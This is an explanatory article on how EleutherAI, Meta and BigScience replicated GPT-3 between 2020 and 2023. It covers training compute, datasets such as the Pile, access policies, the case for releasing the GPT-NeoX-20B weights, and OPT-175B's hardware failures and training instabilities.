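# Open replication of GPT-3-class language models, 2020 to 2023

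## What GPT-3 was and what counts as replicating it

GPT-3 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI described in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters for every word. After reading a few examples of a task, it could translate, answer trivia questions or do three-digit sums. OpenAI published a paper about the model but kept the model private and sold access to it over the internet. Over the next three years, EleutherAI (an independent research collective), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and BigScience (a collaboration of researchers around the company Hugging Face) trained their own models to match GPT-3 and released them. How long replication took depends a good deal on what counts as a replica and who must be able to obtain it.

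### Tokens, weights and prompts

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a language model as an algorithm that predicts a probable next token from the tokens before it. A token is a common string of characters, often a whole short word and sometimes part of a longer one. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and GPT-3 kept the same scheme. To write text, the model calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

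The model computes those probabilities using stored numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. The training program gives the model a stretch of real text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. It repeats this over billions of tokens. A model with only this training, and no further training to follow instructions, is called a base model. The GPT-3 described in the 2020 paper was a base model.

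The architecture is the fixed plan for combining the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and it determines how many there are. GPT-3 passes each token through 96 layers, each of which represents the token as a list of 12,288 numbers, called the width. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a rule for counting parameters that, for a model of GPT-3's proportions, comes to 12 × layers × width². For GPT-3 this is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 173.9 billion. The tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers add roughly 0.6 billion, and the total of about 174.6 billion is the figure in the GPT-3 paper's appendix. Any competent reader of the paper could therefore build a model with GPT-3's architecture and random parameters. Finding the trained values was the expensive part. At two bytes per parameter, they fill a file of about 350 gigabytes, and whoever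 holds that file can run the model and alter it.

People wanted GPT-3's weights because the model could perform a new task from examples in its prompt. Before 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a base model for each task, training it further on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the weights fixed and put the examples in the input text. A few-shot prompt for translation contains some English sentences, each with its French version, followed by an English sentence alone; the most probable continuation is the missing French. The team typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once. One-shot prompts contained an instruction and a single example, and zero-shot prompts contained only the instruction.

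On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score beat the best systems fine-tuned for the same test under the same conditions. GPT-3 did worse on Natural Questions, which draws on fine details in Wikipedia, scoring 29.9% few-shot against 36.6% for a much smaller fine-tuned model. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as the models grew. This finding mattered most to imitators, because a small copy might lack the few-shot ability that made GPT-3 interesting. In one word-prediction test, presenting the task through examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%.

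### Training compute

The standard measure of the effort behind a model is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the final training run. For models of this type a short formula gives it to good accuracy:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which is 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again, so 4 more. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens in training, which gives

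6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ because they start from the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. They also express it as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, meaning that a machine doing a thousand trillion operations per second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years. The formula leaves out the computation for attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. Brown and colleagues estimate that this is usually under 10% of the total for the models they list, and the fuller formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives 1 to 2% for a model as wide as GPT-3, so the omission hardly matters here.

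The same appendix lists T5-11B, a large Google model of the time, at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth as much as the full GPT-3. The next-largest GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Copying the full model in mid-2020 therefore meant a training run ten times larger than nearly any published one. The cost of such a run depends on the chips and how busy the team keeps them.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

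The paper gave would-be replicators a lot of detail. It lists the number of layers, their width, the batch size and the learning rate for all eight models. An appendix adds the optimiser's settings, the schedule on which the learning rate rose and fell, and the rule for increasing the batch size early in training. Engineers call these choices hyperparameters, and finding good ones by trial and error uses compute. Ben Cottier, who reconstructed the spread of GPT-3-like models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, estimated that full disclosure of hyperparameters saves a replicator about 8% of the total compute, with a 90% interval of 1 to 20%. The estimate is rough, but even 1% is a significant amount of money at this scale.

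The paper outlines GPT-3's training data. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the text used in training. WebText2, a collection of linked web pages, supplied 22%, two sets of books 8% each and English Wikipedia 3%. The paper explains how the team cut 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes, using a classifier that favoured pages resembling WebText and a second program that removed near-duplicates. But it describes the book collections, Books1 and Books2, only as "internet-based books corpora", and OpenAI did not release the assembled text, so an outsider could follow the same method but would end up with different data.

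OpenAI also withheld the training code and the weights, so GPT-3 can't be run from its *gpt-3* repository on GitHub. The repository contains samples of the model's writing, the word-scramble and arithmetic tests from the paper, language statistics for the training data, examples of overlap between that data and the benchmarks, and a model card (a short document on the model's properties).

Customers ran GPT-3 through an API, which let their software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) announced the API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta for approved applicants. Customers could have a model trained further on their own examples, but the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. The company gave three reasons for choosing this over an open release. First, selling access would help pay for its research. Second, few outsiders could have run such large models anyway. Third,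 OpenAI could respond to misuse, because it reviewed each application before launch and could cut a customer off, whereas with an open-source model "access cannot be adjusted" once harm appears. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises its point as letting the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access.

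The second reason has held up least well, since many people later ran large models on their own or rented machines. The third describes a real difference between renting a model and owning one, but that difference also has disadvantages for users. Researchers with API access could not look inside the model, and *OPT* (2022) gives this as a reason Meta trained its own. The rented model could also change. OpenAI's launch post promised constant upgrades, and Stoltz and colleagues point to later evidence that OpenAI's models can change even within one named version, while a downloaded copy stays the same. It is therefore somewhat unclear which GPT-3 a replicator should try to match, since the one customers were using came to differ from the one in the paper.

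A license could also give another company full or partial possession of GPT-3. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed the model to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020), so Microsoft could build on it without training a model itself.

### Rival standards of success

Cottier's definition is the strictest in use. He counts a model as a replication if a developer trains it from randomly initialized parameters, its architecture is identical to the original's, and its performance on the same benchmarks differs by no more than 2% (most naturally read as two percentage points of average accuracy). He calls the 2% "somewhat arbitrary" and says he based it partly on intuition and partly on the Meta team's description of its OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3. OPT-175B just met the threshold, but because he based the threshold partly on that description, the result offers little independent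 confirmation that the model replicated GPT-3.

Two points is also a small margin for tests of this kind. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% one-shot and 86.4% few-shot. The weights were the same each time, so changing the prompt moved the score by up to 14 points. Comparing a copy with the original is therefore meaningful only if both are given the same prompts. GPT-3's published scores also contain some error. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, found afterwards that a bug had let some through, and could not afford to train again. This seems to have made little difference on most tests. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3's score fell from 82.3% to 79.3% once they dropped the questions that overlapped with its training text. They could not tell how much of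 that three-point fall came from memorised material, but it is larger than the margin Cottier allows.

Comparable compute is an easier standard to apply. Rethink Priorities uses the label "GPT-3-like" for any model that predicts text token by token, uses all its parameters each time and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Anyone can check the compute from two published numbers, so the standard is a good way to count who had the resources. It is a poor guide to quality, because a team can waste compute on bad data or a faulty run. It can also exclude good models. Research from 2022 on compute-optimal training (the best split between model size and amount of text) showed that a smaller model trained on more text could equal GPT-3 with less compute, roughly a third by Cottier's estimate. That is almost exactly his threshold, so with any further gain in efficiency,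 a model as good as GPT-3 would fall below it.

A copy can also be judged by its usefulness, that is, whether it would serve as well as GPT-3 for someone who wanted the model for a product, an experiment or a fraud. This is what most people care about, but nobody can measure it directly, and benchmarks are an imperfect substitute. Stoltz and colleagues list familiar problems with them, including developers choosing which tests to report and which rival models to run, test questions leaking into training data, and broad claims of general ability resting on narrow tasks.

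In practice, a model can meet some of these standards and fail others. A full-size model from a botched training run meets the compute standard but fails the rest, while a small, well-trained model may be as useful as GPT-3 and still fail Cottier's definition because it has the wrong architecture. The looser term "GPT-3-class" covers a match in either compute or benchmark scores, so it helps to check which one a writer means. Benchmark scores under matched prompts seem the best available measure for dating the spread of an ability, though differences of a point or two are too small to rely on.

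### Four events with different dates

Even with an agreed standard, "GPT-3 had been replicated by such a month" can refer to any of four events.

The earliest of these dates is when another developer first has an equal model. It matters for competition because it helps show how long a lead lasts and how many organisations could build such a system if they chose to. Outsiders may not learn of it for some time. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper and announced it a year after that.

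The next meaning of replication is that researchers can obtain an equal model with the developer's approval, known as gated access. This matters for science because it determines whether people outside the company can examine the weights, test them for bias and repeat each other's experiments. Cottier guessed that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get OPT-175B this way.

The date that matters for misuse is when anyone can download the weights, because the developer then loses control of them and can't recall the copies by changing its policy. OpenAI made this point about GPT-2, whose weights it had eventually released, saying that malicious use is hard to prevent after release.

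Permission for commercial use is a legal event and may come earlier or later than the other events. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) treats the licence as separate from the component it covers. A developer can let everyone download the weights but forbid businesses to use them. Such a clause restrains companies but does little to stop criminals, so the date of a commercial licence is very useful for estimating economic effects and almost useless for estimating danger.

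Even careful writers confuse open release with access on approval. The main table in Rethink Priorities' summary gives 23 months as the time until an equally good model was "open-sourced". That model is OPT-175B, which a footnote describes as available only on approval. The summary also describes GLM-130B, a model from Tsinghua University in Beijing, as requiring approval to download in one place and as available to anyone in another.

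### Open weights and open source

Part of the confusion comes from the word "open". Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the open/closed distinction with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. GPT-3 was at the fourth level. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that people often use "open source" both for fully open models and for downloadable models that anyone can get without requesting access. Developers of the downloadable models usually release the weights but may withhold the training data and code.

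The more exact name for that is open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires more for a system to count as open source. The developer must share the weights, the software used to prepare the data and train the model, and all the training data it can legally share. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. In these terms, Meta's LLaMA models are open weights. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source practice in organisations, give EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX as examples of open source.

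Where the data cannot be shared, the definition accepts a description detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system" (quoted in InfoQ, 2024). In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) argues that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The history of GPT-3 gives his argument some support. OpenAI's paper described its data in more detail than many later developers would, but everyone who set out to match the model still had to assemble their own training set.

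## EleutherAI's attempt: the Pile, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

Several groups tried to recreate GPT-3 in the open, and in early 2021 the news site VentureBeat judged that EleutherAI was perhaps the furthest along. The project began as something of a joke, when Connor Leahy suggested on the chat service Discord that someone should replicate GPT-3. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord server for people who wanted to try. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group was open to anyone, and its members were unpaid. Stella Biderman, who became lead scientist on the group's largest model, later told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 was stifling research on the limits and biases of such models.

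Besides OpenAI's paper, the volunteers needed training code, a lot of text and a very large computer, and they had no money for any of these. EleutherAI (2021) writes in a history of its first year that the founders did not expect to get very far.

### The Pile

GPT-3's training text was unavailable, so EleutherAI had to collect its own. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) explain in *Datasheet for the Pile* that the only sources that then offered enough human-written text on their own were collections derived from Common Crawl. The volunteers were horrified by the average Common Crawl pages they looked at and spent months assembling a better dataset, the Pile. They published the paper describing it on 1 January 2021.

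The Pile holds 825 GiB of text from 22 sources (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). The largest source is a 227 GiB filtered sample of Common Crawl. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021, *The Pile*) extracted its text from the raw web pages because Common Crawl's ready-made text files were of lower quality. Another source, OpenWebText2, imitates OpenAI's WebText by collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Much of the rest has no counterpart in the GPT-3 paper's list of datasets, including 95 GiB of code from GitHub, 90 GiB of biomedical articles, 56 GiB of scientific preprints, 51 GiB of American court opinions and a much smaller set of emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

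Like OpenAI, EleutherAI repeated the sources it considered best. One pass through the Pile includes English Wikipedia three times, the biomedical articles twice and the Common Crawl pages once. The repeats raise the effective size to 1,254 GiB.

To test whether this mixture helped, Gao and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 on the Pile and on two versions of Common Crawl. The Pile model predicted text better on every component of the Pile, as expected from its training on similar text, but it also did better on separate tests. They then ran GPT-3 on samples of the Pile through OpenAI's API and found it weak on material such as academic writing. A model trained on the Pile would therefore have different strengths from GPT-3, even at the same size.

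EleutherAI was unusually frank about where the Pile's text came from. For each source, it recorded whether the text was public, whether the group had followed the host's terms of service and whether the authors had consented. Books3, a 101 GiB collection of books copied from a private file-sharing site, was public but met neither of the other conditions. Gao and colleagues argue that this was fair use under American law because it was non-commercial and turned the books into something that no longer serves a book's purpose. The non-commercial part of that argument is weaker for the companies that later trained on the Pile. Biderman and colleagues list Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, among the models trained on it, and Microsoft and Nvidia used parts of it for a 530-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI now also builds openly licensed collections, such as the Common Pile.

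Building the dataset seems to have delayed EleutherAI less than one might expect. Ben Cottier estimated that the lack of ready-made data delayed the group's largest model by about four weeks, with a 90% interval of one to ten weeks, and that the lack of published training code delayed it by two months.

### GPT-Neo and GPT-J on Google's chips

Leahy already had free use of many TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, through a Google programme for researchers now called the TPU Research Cloud. He had used the programme for an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2. The group wrote its first training code, GPT-Neo, for these chips. It then worked out that training a model of GPT-3's size on the free TPUs would take at least two years, so it used them for smaller models. The table shows the four models the group released up to February 2022, with GPT-3 for comparison.

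| Model | Weights available | Hardware | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 21 March 2021 | Google TPUs | 380 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | MIT |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 21 March 2021 | Google TPUs | 420 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ | MIT |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | Google TPU v3-256 | 402 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | Apache 2.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs | about 472 billion | about 5.7 × 10²² | Apache 2.0 |
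| GPT-3 | never | Nvidia V100 GPUs | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | none |

The compute figures for the first three models come from the GPT-J model card, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, and agree with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The token counts come from the same card, EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo 2.7B* and, for the smallest model, PromptLayer's *gpt-neo-1.3B*. Both licences allow commercial use, so businesses could build on each model as soon as it was available to download.

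EleutherAI almost did not release the two GPT-Neo models. It saw them as practice for a model a hundred times larger and left them in storage for months, assuming that few people would care about "small models". After the release in March 2021, users downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

GPT-J was also a side project. While the group waited for better hardware, one member, Ben Wang, wrote new training code for the spare TPUs. Training took about five weeks on a TPU v3-256, a machine with 256 processor cores, according to InfoQ (2021). GPT-J scored about as well as the GPT-3 model closest to it in size.

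GPT-3 took about 21 times as much compute as GPT-J, so at the same speed it would have taken this machine roughly 105 weeks to train, close to the group's two-year estimate. The match is partly luck, since the group made its estimate before it had Wang's faster code, but the free TPUs were clearly far too few for a model that size.

Jack Clark (2021), in *Import AI 253*, called it "quite mysterious" that Google was supplying compute for copies of GPT-3 while hardly acknowledging it, and asked whether the company wanted such models to spread across the internet. Another explanation is that the programme lent chips to many researchers and nobody senior had thought about this project in particular, but that is a guess.

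### CoreWeave's offer

The hardware for a bigger model came from CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power. CoreWeave approached EleutherAI in late 2020, and the group announced their agreement on 2 January 2021. CoreWeave would supply enough GPUs to train a model of GPT-3's size. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", try to compress the finished model to make it cheaper to run, and release the weights publicly. Neither side would pay the other.

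CoreWeave had business reasons to help. It wanted an open model that its customers could run on its machines, and Biderman told members that the company was excited about breaking the monopoly of Microsoft, which had licensed GPT-3 a few months earlier. CoreWeave also got a small head start, because EleutherAI (2022) delayed the public download of the finished model by seven days to thank its compute donors. During that week, people could use the model through GooseAI, a service run by CoreWeave and the start-up Anlatan, and CoreWeave (2022) advertised its "state-of-the-art" cluster in the press release.

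In January 2021 the group hoped to release a GPT-3-like model as early as August. By July it had code that could train a model with 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide shortage of GPUs had delayed CoreWeave's cluster. The group eventually used the cluster to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters.

### How the group trained NeoX

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the training run in full. The model has 44 layers with a width of 6,144, so the counting rule that worked for GPT-3 gives 12 × 44 × 6,144², or about 19.9 billion parameters. The tables that turn tokens into numbers and back add another 0.6 billion.

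The cluster had twelve servers with eight A100 GPUs each, 96 in all. Each GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, NeoX's weights alone take up 41 gigabytes, and training needs several times more, because the program also stores running averages that it uses to adjust each parameter. The team therefore had to spread every copy of the model over several GPUs, and it combined two ways of doing so:

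- In tensor parallelism, two GPUs share each layer. Each holds half of the layer's parameters and does half of the multiplication, and then they combine their results.
- In pipeline parallelism, the 44 layers form four consecutive blocks on different GPUs, and each block hands its output to the next, as on an assembly line.

Splitting the model two ways and then four ways took eight GPUs, so each server held exactly one copy of NeoX. EleutherAI chose this layout because both kinds of splitting require constant communication, and connections are fastest inside a server. The twelve copies worked on different text, and at the end of each step the servers pooled their proposed adjustments over the slower network between them. In each step, every copy processed 32 groups of four 2,048-token passages. Across the twelve copies, that is 12 × 32 × 4 × 2,048, or about 3.15 million tokens per step.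 Each GPU sustained 117 trillion operations per second (117 TFLOP/s), a little over a third of the 312 trillion that Nvidia gives as the chip's maximum.

The team based its settings on the GPT-3 paper because it could not afford trial runs at this scale. Black and colleagues used the same batch size as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They set the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, between the values OpenAI had used for its 13-billion and 175-billion models, 10 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁵. Their paper gives the rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, but the configuration file has 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, which must be right because only it falls between OpenAI's two values. Black and colleagues concede that their settings were almost certainly not the best ones, since NeoX differed from GPT-3 in its data, its tokens and parts of its architecture.

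Some of those differences were improvements the group had tried on GPT-J. NeoX uses a newer way to mark the positions of tokens, and it runs the two halves of each layer in parallel instead of in sequence, which had raised training speed by 15% in the GPT-J code. It also has its own vocabulary, built from the Pile, which encodes the same text in about 10% fewer tokens because it handles code and scientific terms better. Under Cottier's strict definition, which requires an identical architecture, NeoX would not have counted as a replication at any size.

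One difference was a mistake. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Before either part runs, a step called layer normalisation (LN) rescales the numbers that go in. The team meant both parts to share a single normalisation:

output = x + attention(LN₁(x)) + feed-forward(LN₁(x))

A coding error gave the feed-forward part of GPT-NeoX-20B a separate layer norm, LN₂, with its own parameters. By the time anyone noticed, the run was too far along to restart, and the team could afford only one attempt. Small experiments later found no effect on performance.

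The training run went less smoothly than the paper suggests. In the second instalment of its history, EleutherAI recalls two weeks of trial and error to get the network between the servers working properly. The team wanted to keep every saved version of the model but had set up too little storage, so someone had to move files by hand, and the run crashed more than once because nobody did. The group had left its training charts public without announcing them, and an anonymous user of the message board 4chan was the first outsider to notice, in November 2021.

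### How much compute NeoX took

Black and colleagues do not give a total in FLOP, but the formula from the GPT-3 paper supplies one. Training lasted 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens, or about 472 billion tokens, so

6 × 20 billion × 472 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²² FLOP.

This is 18% of GPT-3's total, and it also falls short of the 10²³ that Rethink Priorities requires of a "GPT-3-like" model.

According to the group's own history, training ended after 400 billion tokens, which would give 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The same history puts one pass through the Pile at about 300 billion tokens, but the token counts in the NeoX paper imply about 343 billion, so both of the history's token counts were probably rounded down. The paper's figure is better because it follows from the configuration file.

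Estimating from the hardware gives a higher number. Black and colleagues report 1,830 hours of training, and 96 GPUs running that long at 117 TFLOP/s would perform 7.4 × 10²² operations. Most of the gap probably arises because the GPUs saved memory by discarding many intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, which raises the work from 6 to about 8 operations per parameter per token. At 8 operations, 20 billion parameters and 472 billion tokens give 7.6 × 10²², close to the hardware estimate. The recalculation did not train the model any further, so 5.7 × 10²² is the right figure to compare with GPT-3's. Cottier's posts give two different compute figures for NeoX, and anyone quoting one should check how he arrived at it.

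Tests, scaling trials and evaluation took the equivalent of another 920 hours on the same machines, half as long as the final run.

EleutherAI planned to stop training GPT-NeoX-20B after one pass through the Pile and release it at the end of 2021. But the model was still improving, so the team started a second pass and stopped in late January 2022. The model was trained on about 23 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. A few months later, DeepMind estimated that the compute-optimal ratio was about 20, and EleutherAI has since boasted that it accidentally trained the first compute-optimal language model.

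### The case for releasing the weights

Many people told EleutherAI that it should not release large language models. The group gave its fullest answer in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which was online by June 2021, and Black and colleagues extended that answer when GPT-NeoX-20B came out.

EleutherAI's first argument for releasing its models was that they would help safety research. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and some abilities, such as learning from examples in a prompt, become noticeable only in large models. GPT-3 had been in use for a year without disaster, so the group thought a copy would be safe to study and that research should start before models became dangerous. Black and colleagues could cite papers that earlier releases had made possible, including work on how models memorise their training text. The group also offered partly trained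 versions of NeoX to anyone who asked, for research on how abilities develop during training, but long afterwards it had received no serious requests.

It also argued that withholding a copy would achieve little. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because readers learned that simply making a model larger worked. "The only secret was that it was possible," the group wrote. It expected nearly all of the serious harm to come from governments and large companies, which could now build their own models. By then, several companies in China, South Korea and the United States had announced very large models.

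The 99% figure is a guess, and the group's argument goes further than its own experience supports. It wrote that if volunteers with donated compute could build such a model, just about anyone could, but it had not built one at the time and never did. It took 19 months to reach less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute, using free hardware from two companies. A fairer conclusion is that rich organisations could copy GPT-3 and everyone else depended on their gifts. A public release makes a real difference to everyone else, which is the reason both to want it and to worry about it.

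On disinformation, the group compared language models to Photoshop, which people had learned to live with. Leahy told VentureBeat that anyone who wanted to spread extremist views would find it cheaper to hire a troll farm. That was plausible for the models of 2021, but it depended on the relative price and quality of machine and human writing, and both were changing quickly.

The group took most seriously the objection that open models would speed up AI development in general, leaving less time to make powerful systems safe. Black and colleagues replied that the laboratories working hardest to advance AI already had better models and would learn little from NeoX. They expected the release to help mainly people with less money, and hoped that more of those people would work on ethics and safety.

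This is a good answer for the weights but a weaker one for the Pile, which leading AI companies did use. When Gao and colleagues published the dataset, they wrote that it might bring powerful AI sooner. They accepted that risk because they thought halting technological development was close to impossible and that making AI safe would require experiments with real systems.

EleutherAI said it would not publish a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Black and colleagues also stressed that their case for release depended on the circumstances of this particular release.

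### Why it stopped at 20 billion parameters

The group had promised a full-size GPT-3 but delivered a model with about a ninth of the parameters. The usual explanation is the GPU shortage, and both the compute requirements and the group's statements at the time support it. GPT-3 needed 5.5 times as much compute as NeoX, so a full-size run on the same 96 GPUs would have taken about 10,000 hours, or 14 months without a break. In July 2021 the group wrote that the code was ready and only the hardware was missing, and its announcement of NeoX mentions months of shipping delays caused by the shortage.

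Unpaid labour explains the project's slow pace better than it explains the model's size. Phang and colleagues describe volunteers who lost interest, delivered late or never finished their work, and most of those who stayed had day jobs. Large numbers of members left only after the model's release. Leahy and others launched Conjecture in March 2022, Wang and Gao joined OpenAI, and Stability AI hired most of those who worked on image generation. The group had taught its members skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but didn't pay them. These departures came too late to affect the model's size, but they largely explain why no larger one followed.

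Another explanation, given by one member, is that many in the group did not want to speed up a race to build larger models. These worries were real, and AI safety was a constant topic on the server, but they fit the record poorly as the reason the group stopped at 20 billion parameters. Throughout 2021 the group said publicly that it meant to train a 175-billion-parameter model, and it argued in print that models of that size were safe to release. The explanation is more believable for the period after February 2022, when continuing would have required new hardware and new people for a project that some members already had doubts about.

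EleutherAI had trained large models because researchers had no other way to get them, but by the end of 2022 there was less need for it to do so. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely downloadable language model when it was released. By the end of 2022, it was tied with two other models for sixth largest, and the largest was the size of GPT-3.

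## The two full-size training runs: Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM

Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, and BigScience released BLOOM that July. Both models were about as large as GPT-3, a size EleutherAI had aimed for but not reached. Meta rented nearly a thousand GPUs, and BigScience had a grant of time on a French public supercomputer. Both trained on Nvidia A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the A100s EleutherAI had used for NeoX. Both teams also published the notes their engineers kept during training, which show what went wrong and what the engineers tried.

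| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| Layers × width | 96 × 12,288 | 96 × 12,288 | 70 × 14,336 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 366 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| GPUs | 10,000 V100 | 992 A100 | 384 A100 |
| Running time | 14.8 days without interruptions | 56 to 63 days | 118 days |
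| Weights | private | on approval | open download |

The GPU count and running time for GPT-3 come from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which relied partly on OpenAI's measurements.

### Meta's use of GPT-3's settings

Meta's engineers followed OpenAI's paper and kept most of GPT-3's settings, partly to lower the risk of an unstable run, according to *OPT*. OPT-175B has GPT-3's number of layers and width, reads 2,048 tokens at a time and divides text into tokens the same way. Meta set the random starting values by following a script in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free library for training large models. According to its file name, the script is a setup for GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

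Meta changed some of GPT-3's training settings. OPT-175B processed 2 million tokens per step, compared with GPT-3's 3.2 million, and its learning rate peaked at 12 × 10⁻⁵, twice OpenAI's value. A higher rate makes each step larger and the run more likely to fail. Meta's engineers later had to lower the rate several times. OpenAI's value might have caused fewer problems, but nobody has tested this.

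The training text came from three existing collections: news, stories and books that Meta had used for an earlier model, parts of EleutherAI's Pile, and Reddit conversations. The team kept only the longest chain of replies from each Reddit thread, which cut that collection by about two thirds. It found the Pile "particularly full of duplicate documents" and removed the duplicates. It also dropped several of the Pile's sources, some because they had caused sudden jumps in the training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Meta's list does not include the GitHub code, biomedical articles and court opinions that set the Pile apart. The final corpus came to about 180 billion tokens, so a run of 300 billion tokens went through it about 1.7 times.

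### Failing machines and a diverging model

Hardware failures forced the team to restart OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times in two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set the faulty ones aside and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. They estimate that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times. In total, they took more than 100 machines out of service. If each machine held the usual eight GPUs, the run used 124 machines at once, so the team replaced nearly as many as it was using.

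Training was also unstable. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, normally falls slowly. Several times OPT-175B's loss shot up and did not come back down, which engineers call divergence. Meta's team usually responded by returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with a lower learning rate.

Rapid growth in the last layer's outputs and a falling loss scale were warning signs that helped the engineers choose a checkpoint. OPT-175B stored its weights in float16, a compact number format in which very small values turn into zero. To protect the tiny adjustments made during training, the program multiplies the loss by a large factor, called the loss scale, which enlarges every adjustment, and divides by the same factor afterwards. If the enlarged numbers are too large for the format, the program skips that step and lowers the factor. A factor that keeps falling towards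 zero therefore means that the numbers keep overflowing. The team looked for checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's outputs would shrink.

The team also tried other fixes while the model was training:

- It tightened the limit on how far a single step could move the weights, from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped early in the run.
- It switched to a simpler optimiser, but progress soon stalled and it switched back.
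- It reset the loss scale, which rescued the run on some occasions.
- It installed a newer version of Megatron-LM, which ran faster and slowed the growth of the numbers in the last layer.

Nobody knows how much each change contributed, because a proper comparison would have required training the model again without that change. Meta published its logbook partly for this reason, hoping that others would improve on what it called "ad-hoc design decisions".

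### How long OPT-175B should have taken

Meta reports up to 147 trillion operations per second (147 TFLOP/s) per GPU, or 1.46 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for all 992 GPUs. By the usual formula, training OPT-175B requires 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which would ideally take about 25 days at that speed.

That is probably too short, because the 147 TFLOP/s may include the memory-saving recalculation that raised NeoX's work from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. Meta's paper does not specify, but the logbook contains a strong clue. A web page titled *OPT-175B* quotes the logbook's total as 4.30 × 10²³ operations, and

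8 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 4.2 × 10²³.

The small remainder roughly equals the operations that attention adds. Meta therefore seems to have counted repeated operations in the total, and presumably did the same for the speed. If so, the ideal time is 4.30 × 10²³ ÷ 1.46 × 10¹⁷ = 2.95 million seconds, or 34 days.

Training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 days, although Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, gives 56. At the run's best speed, 147 TFLOP/s, the same work would have taken 34 days, or 54% to 61% of the actual time. Repairs, restarts and steps repeated after a divergence took up some of the rest. Some was probably lost because the cluster did not always run at its best speed.

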